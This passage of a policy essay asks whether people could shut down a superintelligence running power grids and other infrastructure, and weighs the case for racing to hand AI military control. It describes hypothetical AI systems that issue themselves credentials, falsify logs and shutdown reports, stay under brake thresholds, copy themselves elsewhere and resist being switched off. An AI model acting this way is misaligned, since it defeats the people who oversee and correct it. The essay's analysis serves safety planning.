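| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

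Their example does not require a system close to superintelligence. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It keeps creating new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. The model's developer can't step in because it licensed the model without keeping any control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

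Detection is hard partly because companies do most of their testing before they deploy a system. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud providers that run advanced models. That would reveal much less about a model running on an organisation's own computers. OpenAI hopes to speed up the response with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). One AI would monitor the reasoning of others, which removes the delay of waiting for a human but makes the shutdown depend on the monitor.

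People also have to agree on what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a huge cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI was responsible. But the scenario assumed that the AI agents had already spread around the world, so this was largely a judgement about acting too late.

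US law would make cutting the power slow. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap, 2026) explains that the grid's rules were written without considering that anyone might urgently need to disconnect an industrial site, or that a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the agent could have copied itself by then. PJM, the largest US grid operator, has said that it lacks the authority to cut power to data centres, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a federal emergency order in October 2026 let a power distributor direct large customers to their backup supplies, which frees electricity for everyone else but leaves the servers running.

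A president might stretch existing emergency powers to disconnect a data centre. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Disconnecting a data centre would be a new use of these powers, and officials would be improvising while the system was still running.

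Backup power makes it harder to shut down a system by cutting off its electricity. When a power line failed near Washington, data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to their own supplies within about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. Lights flickered as far away as Chicago, so disconnecting many data centres at once could also disturb the grid for other users. Diesel generators eventually run out of fuel, but that can take days, and a system that can copy itself could move to other machines before then.

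The legal gaps are the weakest support for L3, because a legislature could close them. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. They chose to study a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can locate, since officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly ignore legal obstacles. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

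In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer explored three extreme options for responding to a rogue AI system that had already spread worldwide: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reports Vermeer's view that shutting down the whole internet would be particularly difficult.

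### When the system runs the grid

People can stop a system by cutting its grid power only if they still control the grid. Suppose the imaginary grid company has handed switching to a superintelligence, and a court orders the company to cut power to the data centre where the superintelligence runs. A dispatcher tells the system to disconnect the two lines that feed the site. The system could refuse, report both lines disconnected while leaving one connected, supply the site through a third line, or warn that disconnecting the lines would black out a city. The dispatcher would struggle to check such a report or warning, because the dispatcher sees the grid only through the system's displays.

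The company could send a crew to the substation to open the switches by hand. The crew would need accurate maps, working radios and some assurance that the order was genuine. If the same system ran the communication networks, it could interfere with the radios and with the network disconnection in step 5. If it also ran the banks, it could pay for computers in another country.

Handing over infrastructure could make several of the six steps fail together, so they may not be six separate chances to stop a system. Colgan and colleagues make a similar point about the people involved. Attempts to stop a system can fail because the developer is unwilling to act, because it is unable to, because the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against it, or because people do not agree in time that control is lost. If these four failures were independent and each had a 10% chance,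 all four would happen together once in 10,000 cases. But a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would otherwise act.

People could let the system handle routine switching and still keep a way to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends that all large-scale power generation and distribution have a physical shutdown under human control that nobody can bypass by hacking, and that restarting require two people on site. The system could then no longer fake the result. But a switch that blacks out a whole region also cuts off the hospitals, so people may be unwilling to use it.

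### What it costs to switch off something essential

When Thomas Edison died in October 1931, some Americans suggested honouring him by briefly cutting the current at the country's power stations. MIRI's essay describes a government plan for a two-minute blackout that collapsed after an outcry over lost productivity and danger to life. President Herbert Hoover gave a simpler explanation in *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931), saying he had made inquiries and learned that stopping the current "even for an instant, would result in death somewhere in the country". Fire protection, water supplies, lifts and hospitals relied on electricity. He asked people to turn off their lights for one minute instead. According to American Heritage's *greatest inventor dies*, households across the country did so.

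Edison had opened his first central power station in New York only 49 years earlier. Nobody doubted that engineers could stop the generators, and electricity had no goals to defend. The episode shows that a country can become unable to switch something off safely even when the thing doesn't resist. It doesn't show what people would do in an emergency, because a tribute is a poor reason to risk lives.

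The 2003 blackout gives an idea of the harm a loss of power can do. It reached Canada as well as New York, and some parts of the United States had no power for up to four days. A joint US-Canadian task force put the American cost at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The MIRI essay's figure of 90 deaths matches a later statistical estimate for New York City alone.

The essay says that the Texas grid went down for over two weeks in the blackout of February 2021 and that some 700 people died. The official figures are lower. Federal regulators found that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and the state health department attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm, including some unrelated to the power cuts. The figure of about 700 is close to a news organisation's estimate of excess deaths.

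Texas also provides evidence against L3. The state's grid operator ordered most of those power cuts because demand had exceeded supply and the whole grid was minutes from collapse. It was the largest deliberate power cut in US history. So people will order a deadly blackout when the alternative is clearly worse. The operators had meters that showed the danger, clear authority to act and a rule for when to act. But people who suspected a superintelligence of misalignment might have none of these.

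### How sure people would have to be

Let *C* be the harm from the outage that a shutdown would cause, *H* the harm of the disaster it would avoid, and *p* the probability of that disaster if the system keeps running. A shutdown causes harm *C* for certain and avoids an average harm of *p* × *H*, so it is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that authorities restrict infrastructure once an incident threatens about as much damage as the restrictions would do.

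Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disaster would cost $10 trillion and that experts initially give it a probability of one in 1,000. As the country relies more on the system, a shutdown becomes more expensive and people need stronger evidence to justify it. The last column shows how strong that evidence must be, measured by how many times more likely it would be if the system were dangerous than if it were safe.

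| What the system does | Cost of a shutdown | Probability of disaster needed | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | $1 billion | 0.01% | None, because the initial 0.1% is enough |
| Runs routine switching, and staff can take over | $100 billion | 1% | 10 times |
| Runs the whole grid, and few staff could replace it | $2 trillion | 20% | 250 times |
| Runs the grid, ports, banks and hospitals | $6 trillion | 60% | 1,500 times |

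The last two rows require strong evidence, meaning a sign that a safe system would hardly ever give. A dangerous system that understood this would try to avoid giving that sign.

The table assumes that a shutdown always works. If it worked only half the time, the probability of disaster needed to justify it would double. That probability would rise to 40% in the third row and to an impossible 120% in the fourth, where a shutdown would therefore never be justified. Even if shutdowns always worked, an official who acted at a 20% probability would do so unnecessarily four times out of five. When a shutdown did prevent a disaster, people would still see only the blackout.

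However, $10 trillion may be far too low an estimate of the harm from permanently losing human control. If the harm were equivalent to $1,000 trillion, even the $6 trillion shutdown would be worth its cost once the probability of that loss reached 0.6%. Someone who accepts that figure should be willing to shut down the system on modest evidence, however much the country depends on it. But the people who had to approve the shutdown would probably disagree about both the harm and the probability, and those who doubted the danger would still be right that the blackout would certainly kill people.

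A country can also lower the threshold by making the outage less harmful. If stockpiles of food and medicine, along with backup power for hospitals, cut the cost of a shutdown from $2 trillion to $500 billion, the probability needed would fall from 20% to 5%. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to act, and that a hostile system that knew this might be less willing to act against people.

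### Three failures that people stopped

On May 6, 2010, a fund manager's program was selling large numbers of E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. Buyers withdrew, and the price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete them. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, even though the program went on selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

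The five-second pause worked before anyone understood the crash, and nobody had to stop the program. But the pause covered only one market. US regulators found in their final report that more than 20,000 trades in other securities took place that afternoon at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some for a penny a share. Exchanges cancelled those trades afterwards. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

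The trading firm Knight Capital had no such brake on August 1, 2012. A technician had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, and old code on that server began sending orders without stopping. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

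Knight owned the machines, and its staff had the authority to switch them off and faced no opponent. They lost most of an hour because they tried to understand and repair the fault while it continued. They regained control too late to keep the firm independent, and a rival bought it within a year.

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The US government's alert on the attack says they also tried to hinder recovery by wiping computers, damaging the devices that carried commands to substations and scheduling shutdowns of backup power for servers. Operators nevertheless restored power within hours by sending crews to substations to close breakers by hand, though the companies were still working with reduced automation two months later.

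The attack on Ukraine's grid is the best precedent for the view that people could take control back, because crews restored power by hand after the attack had disabled the software. But the hackers reached only part of the country's distribution network, and the high-voltage grid that supplied it stayed up. The crews also knew how to run their networks manually. After a nationwide collapse, engineers would have to restart power stations that need electricity to start, then reconnect the grid piece by piece.

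### Fallbacks against a system that expects them

The great advantage of manual operation is that a person at a breaker can move it without the system's permission. A superintelligence would have trouble preventing this everywhere without robots or human helpers. It could make manual operation much harder by changing the grid. If it balanced supply by adjusting millions of batteries, cars and solar panels every second, no number of crews could do the same work by hand. It might build such a grid simply because the design was cheaper, without any hostile motive.

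People also lose the skills for manual operation when they don't use them. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual loss of control as people come to depend on AI and their own competence fades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but with the automation off, many struggled to keep track of their position and decide what to do next. Grid dispatchers might likewise lose the ability to decide which breaker to close well before crews forget how to close one.

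People can lose skills quickly when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study compared different patients over a few months, so something else might explain part of the drop.

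Keeping networks separate depends more on discipline than on skill. An isolated control room is hard to attack from outside, but someone eventually has to bring in an update or connect a laptop. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, is widely believed to have reached an isolated site on a USB drive. A superintelligence could prepare the update or persuade the person carrying it. Isolation also helps little if the company has put the superintelligence inside the network to run it.

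A company that uses several suppliers can remove one system without a blackout, provided the others can take over its work. If three systems each run a third of the grid and the company removes one, each of the remaining two has to take on 50% more work. This fallback is less reliable if the systems share training methods or cloud providers, or have reason to cooperate with one another. It also does nothing to preserve human skill, so people might be able to remove any one AI system but still be unable to manage without AI.

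Automatic brakes would probably keep working longest if people stopped practising, as long as engineers kept testing them. But a system that knew the brake's threshold could stay just below it, or set off the brake on purpose to cause disruption. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic brakes mainly for accidents. Against an adversary, he prefers measures that people escalate deliberately and keep in place until they are sure the danger has gone. A system could hide dormant copies of itself on household devices and restart once the networks came back.

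Gruetzemacher's more promising idea is to rely on physical and mathematical limits, so that people do not have to outsmart the system. A robot, for example, could be built to stop working unless it regularly received a permission code from hardware that people control. A system that anticipated this would still need the code. It could try to trick or threaten the people who issue it, but that would be riskier than changing a line of software. This works best for machines that are safe when they stop. A power grid is not, so people would die whenever the mechanism failed and shut the grid down.

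The physical switch and the crews who can run the grid afterwards are therefore useful mainly together, and only the crews need constant practice. The imaginary company could run its grid by hand for one day a month. If the system normally saves it $10,000 an hour, each drill would cost $240,000 in lost savings. That adds up to nearly $3 million a year, plus the cost of extra dispatchers. The operator across the border could skip the drills and charge its customers less.

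## What is gained by handing over control first

Premise C1 is that whoever hands over control first gains a large advantage. The premise applies to much more than a grid operator's savings, and its best-known defenders are thinking mainly about armies.

### The case for moving first

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched its numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner, who had researched the control of advanced AI at OpenAI, expects superintelligent researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead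 of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's, and a lead of months could be too if progress is fast enough.

A companion essay, *IIIc. Superalignment*, comes closer to C1. Aschenbrenner expects people to build AI into many critical systems within a few years, including military ones, because "failure to do so would mean complete dominance by adversaries". He doubts that promises to keep a human in the loop will last, since people once promised not to connect AI to the internet and later did so. He also calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved problem, but he thinks researchers can solve it. He therefore accepts C1 along with much of L2.

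The Pentagon's policy is to adopt AI quickly. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sent senior leaders a memorandum setting out an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either risk. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

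The memorandum was one of three issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, summed up the policy by saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

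Hegseth did not define "alignment", but CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, takes it to mean AI alignment. On that reading, he was telling the department to accept some risk that its systems would pursue the wrong objectives. By speed he meant how fast the department learns and puts new tools into use, not how fast a weapon reacts. He did not tell commanders to drop human approval, but he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The rule requiring human judgement over the use of force is a department directive, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though the memorandum does not mention the rule.

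### Three ways of being first

A country might be first to build a superintelligence, first to use it in weapons and infrastructure, or first to let it act without approval. These bring different gains, and rivals can copy some of them faster than others:

| What a country does first | What it may gain | How a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the system | Faster research, better weapon designs, new ways to hack an enemy | Builds its own or steals a copy |
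| Uses it in weapons and infrastructure | Better targeting and planning, cheaper power | Reorganises its own forces and networks, which may take years |
| Gives it the final say | The time and staff that approval requires, and action when communications fail | Drops its own approval step, perhaps within a day |

Aschenbrenner's evidence is mostly about the advantage of building better technology first, not of handing control to it. The coalition won the Gulf War with better sensors and guided bombs, under human command. He suggests that merely having the first superintelligences might be decisive, even before they were widely deployed, because they could hack an enemy's forces and shut them down. That would not require giving up human control, since a president could approve each of those attacks and still win.

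Widespread use of AI brings further gains, many of which are also compatible with human approval. With Maven, for example, an army unit needed far fewer people for targeting, but people still decided whether to fire. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommends AI-enhanced weapons, intelligence and command, which it considers crucial to defence, but none of these requires giving AI the final say.

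Giving the system the final say mainly saves the time people would have spent checking its work, and how much that matters depends on how long the rest of the job takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human engineers need 60 months to develop a new interceptor and a superintelligence needs six. If people then spend two months reviewing the design, the country has its interceptor after eight months. Review reduces the time saved from 54 months to 52, and a rival without a superintelligence is still more than four years behind.

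Review is a bigger disadvantage when the rival has an equally good system. A rival that skips review finishes four designs in 24 months, while the careful country finishes three. The two investment firms differed in the same way. But the careful country can stop reviewing designs once it sees itself falling behind, whereas copying a reorganised army would take longer. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

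A country that is first to give AI the final say gains a lasting advantage only if it can use its brief lead to do something its rival cannot reverse, such as winning a war.

### When waiting means losing

In some fights, the side that waits for human approval loses before the approval arrives. Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, and its crew needs 20 seconds to check that the missile is hostile and order the guns to fire. The crew has enough time if the missile flies at 300 metres a second and takes 50 seconds to arrive, but not if it flies at 900 metres a second and arrives in under 17 seconds.

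This is a good argument for letting guns like Phalanx fire by themselves, but a much weaker one for giving a superintelligence control of the navy. The gun does one narrow job that needs no general intelligence, and decisions about whether to start a war or where to send the fleet rarely have to be made in 17 seconds.

Even in missile defence, firing sooner can be a mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile aimed at radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

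The human crew in the loop had little besides the system's own classification to judge by. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The army had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate could kill allies, and two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged were friendly.

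Patriot had also failed in the opposite way in 1991, when a timing error in one battery's software stopped it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Requiring human approval would not have saved them, because the crew never got a proper chance to fire. The two wars suggest that the right amount of automation depends on what is in the sky, and that designers may have to choose it before they know what will be there.

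With nuclear weapons, a false alarm could be far worse than a late response. On September 26, 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen, as the World Economic Forum (2018) recounts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, soon had reports of five American missiles. He had no authority to launch, but his superiors relied on his report. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and did not fully trust the new satellites. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

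Petrov could not be sure he was right, and if the attack had been real, Soviet leaders would have lost several minutes because of his decision. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack. His decision is better evidence for the value of having time and an independent reason to doubt the sensors than for the value of having a human make the judgment. A superintelligence might have reasoned as he did. Rendall and colleagues worry more about less capable AI, which might overlook things that people grasp intuitively.

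Soviet planners also feared that waiting would leave nobody alive to order retaliation. They built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting firing orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

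Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that weaker states losing ground might find such automation attractive. In Hoffman's account, however, Perimeter automated most of the process but left the last step to people. It also reduced the need for speed, because leaders who expected their country to retaliate even if they died had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. A country that fears losing by waiting can sometimes make waiting safer, for example by hiding its missiles on submarines.

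### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other lead "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". In a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes whether AI could ever give a superpower such an advantage from whether the United States could get it soon enough to justify the attempt. Being much stronger is not enough for such an advantage, since the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted.

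*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for the military version of this advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can still resist coercion.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably neutralize an enemy's nuclear forces. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises the possibility that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems.

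Fearon doubts that any of this would be reliable enough. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden stockpile at nearly the same time. Suppose a country has 200 hidden weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each weapon could be no more than about 1 in 1,900. The attacker would also have to know that its system was this good, and nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy.

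Hacking could improve the attacker's odds, because one successful attack on a command system might disable all 200 weapons at once. Fearon replies that countries can isolate those systems more thoroughly, and that any disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Defenders could also add decoys or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Drug smugglers routinely get past border controls, and missile defences could not stop a bomb already inside the country.

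If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that reached superintelligence second could lose much of its influence and wealth but would not have to surrender.

Fearon's argument doesn't cover the cases where L2 and L3 would matter most. He has no answer to a system that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, and he says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own. He also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them.

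That objection is a reason to be less confident in deterrence, but it does not help anyone plan a first strike. The attacker would need to be nearly certain that every countermeasure had failed, because the defender could retaliate with only a few surviving weapons. Fearon therefore seems more persuasive about what a cautious government would attempt than about what a superintelligence could do. Still, Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

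### What a lead of a few months is worth

By late 2026 the measured leads were short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Neither figure exactly measures one country's lead over another, because American companies had stronger models they had not released, and Chinese companies might have too.

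A lead of three months means more when progress is faster. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be at the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that Google DeepMind's researchers estimated, and at five times that pace:

| Lead | At tenfold growth a year | If progress were five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times the effective computing power | 18 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | About 800 times |

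Aschenbrenner could be right that a few months would separate a roughly human-level system from a far superior one, but 800 times the effective computing power does not make an army 800 times stronger. If both countries need two years to build new drones and train people to use them, a country that starts three months earlier gets the drones three months before its rival. It can gain much more from hacking, which requires little construction. The country gets that advantage by building the system first, and its leaders could still approve each attack.

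Rivals might also close the gap by stealing the model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that poor security made this easy for China, and he wanted AI companies to protect their work better. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader faces a problem whether or not spying works. Successful spying lets the rival keep pace cheaply, while a rival that can't steal the model and expects to lose has more reason to attack data centres before the system is ready. They also argue that slow progress is unlikely to produce a decisive lead, because other countries would anticipate it and the benefits would spread across borders.

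Aschenbrenner's own case for leading is partly about safety. He argues that a country well ahead can use some of its lead to check that its systems are safe, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of rapid progress. He considers a two-year lead healthy and thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin. By that standard, the gaps of late 2026 were too small. A six-month pause is twice as long as a three-month lead and would use up nearly all of a seven-month one.

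### A prize that depends on control

Suppose Aschenbrenner is right, and a country builds a system that can defeat a nuclear superpower. Katzke and Futerman point out that the country is itself a nuclear superpower. If it lost control of the system, it would face the weapon it had built to use against its rival. To give the country a decisive advantage, the system would also have to outmatch every other AI, so the country could not count on another AI for help.

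Katzke and Futerman add that control is most likely to fail in the same circumstances that would make the system decisive. A sudden leap in ability leaves little time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and a race draws people and computing power away from that work. They argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should therefore expect a higher risk of losing control than someone who doesn't, but they take no position on how likely that loss is overall.

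After a handover, the superintelligence might find its owner easier to defeat than the rival. The rival can isolate its command systems and hide its missiles, but the owner has connected its own weapons, power grid and communications to the superintelligence and shown it how they work. A superintelligence that is too weak to win the war its owner wants could therefore still be able to take over from its owner.

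A calculation with invented numbers shows how being first to hand over control can be worth less when the system is more powerful. The average result is the gain times the chance that control holds, minus the loss times the chance that it fails.

| System | Gain if control holds | Loss if it fails | Chance that control holds | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat better than rivals' | 10 | 20 | 99% | 9.7 |
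| Far better | 50 | 200 | 90% | 25 |
| Able to defeat a superpower | 100 | 1,000 | 70% | −230 |

The same method applies to giving a system the final say. Suppose the owner of the "far better" system drops human approval, which raises the gain from 50 to 55 but lowers the chance of keeping control from 90% to 80%. The average result falls from 25 to 4. If the chance fell by only one percentage point, however, dropping approval would raise the average result. That could happen when approval has already become a formality that protects nobody. The owner would then do better to improve the checks than to treat their removal as a success.

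Supporters of moving first can reasonably reply that control comes in degrees. A country with a powerful system that mostly obeys may be better off than one without such a system, just as an army that sometimes disobeys is better than no army. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. Katzke and Futerman describe how such a gamble could look rational. A government will go ahead if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome if it holds back.

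Patriot shows how partial control can be worthwhile. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, but the task force counted eight of their nine engagements with ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It called for more operator involvement and for changes to the software and training, and the army kept using the system. This was possible because the batteries did not resist correction and one battery's mistake did not disable the others. The reply is therefore persuasive for systems that people can still stop and repair. If a superintelligence had final authority over a country's weapons, partial control might last only until the system and its owner disagreed about something important.

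## Whether rivals would do it anyway, and whether that justifies it

Someone who accepts that a handover is dangerous may still think refusing is pointless because rivals will hand over control whatever we do (premise C2). People usually have China in mind. Even if they are right about China, they still need to show that its recklessness would excuse another country for taking the same risk.

### What China is trying to build

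Some Chinese companies openly want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AI would reach it in three stages, according to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. In the first, AI had learned from human writing. In the second, which was just starting, it would act in the world on goals that people set. In the third, it would learn directly from raw data about the physical world and improve itself. Alizila's *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure* describes the company's plan to spend at least $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. Wu said that more spending would follow.

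Alibaba is not alone. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on AI that improves itself. The company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

American companies are spending far more. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. That averages over $160 billion each, about nine times what Alibaba plans to spend in a year.

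The Chinese government seems to have priorities other than building superintelligence. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They have also been reluctant to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington permitted some sales, because they want China to make its own. A government racing to superintelligence would presumably have allowed the purchases. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington's decision to permit sales suggests the US government has not raced consistently either.

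Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people and companies associated with the United States created and spread almost all the talk of a Chinese race for superintelligence.

This evidence is mostly about what China does in public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. Official views could also change quickly. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. Officials who come to believe that might hold back, or decide that China has to develop such AI first.

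### Building it and putting it in charge

None of this shows whether China would put a superintelligence in charge of its missiles or power grid. A lack of interest in superintelligence also wouldn't show that China was cautious about delegating control to AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on getting AI into every level of the economy, in ways they can monitor and steer.

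Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models a year or two behind America's and trying to win by using them better. China's weaker AI would already be working with robots, drones and missile-targeting systems while America's stronger AI was still answering questions in a data centre. The essay argues that China would worry more about the gap if it believed in superintelligence, though the evidence for this account is mostly personal conversations. If the account is right, C2 is more plausible for the AI of 2026 than for a superintelligence. But China might still give a superintelligence control without ever deciding to, by connecting weaker AI to a great deal of infrastructure and then upgrading it.

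Chinese rules do try to keep people in charge. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a 2024 government-backed safety framework included a warning that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Geopolitechs explains that guidelines for AI agents, issued in May 2026, distinguish between decisions only people may make, decisions people can authorise an agent to make, and decisions an agent can make alone, with users keeping the final say over all of them.

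However, a final say can become a formality, and the State Council of China says the guidelines are also meant to speed up the use of agents. The guidelines are weak evidence of what the Chinese army will do. Perhaps a better reason to expect caution is that the Party would also lose its power to a system nobody could overrule.

Another developer could still make C2 true. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose ten developers could each build a superintelligence, and each had a 10% chance of giving it control of infrastructure. If they decided independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would do it. In late 2026 far fewer than ten developers were close to the frontier, but the number could grow as computing gets cheaper.

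### How belief in a race can start one

If American officials expect China to stop requiring human approval for some weapons, they may stop requiring it themselves. If Chinese officials notice and do the same, the Americans' prediction will seem correct. But C2 was false if China would have kept requiring approval for as long as the United States did.

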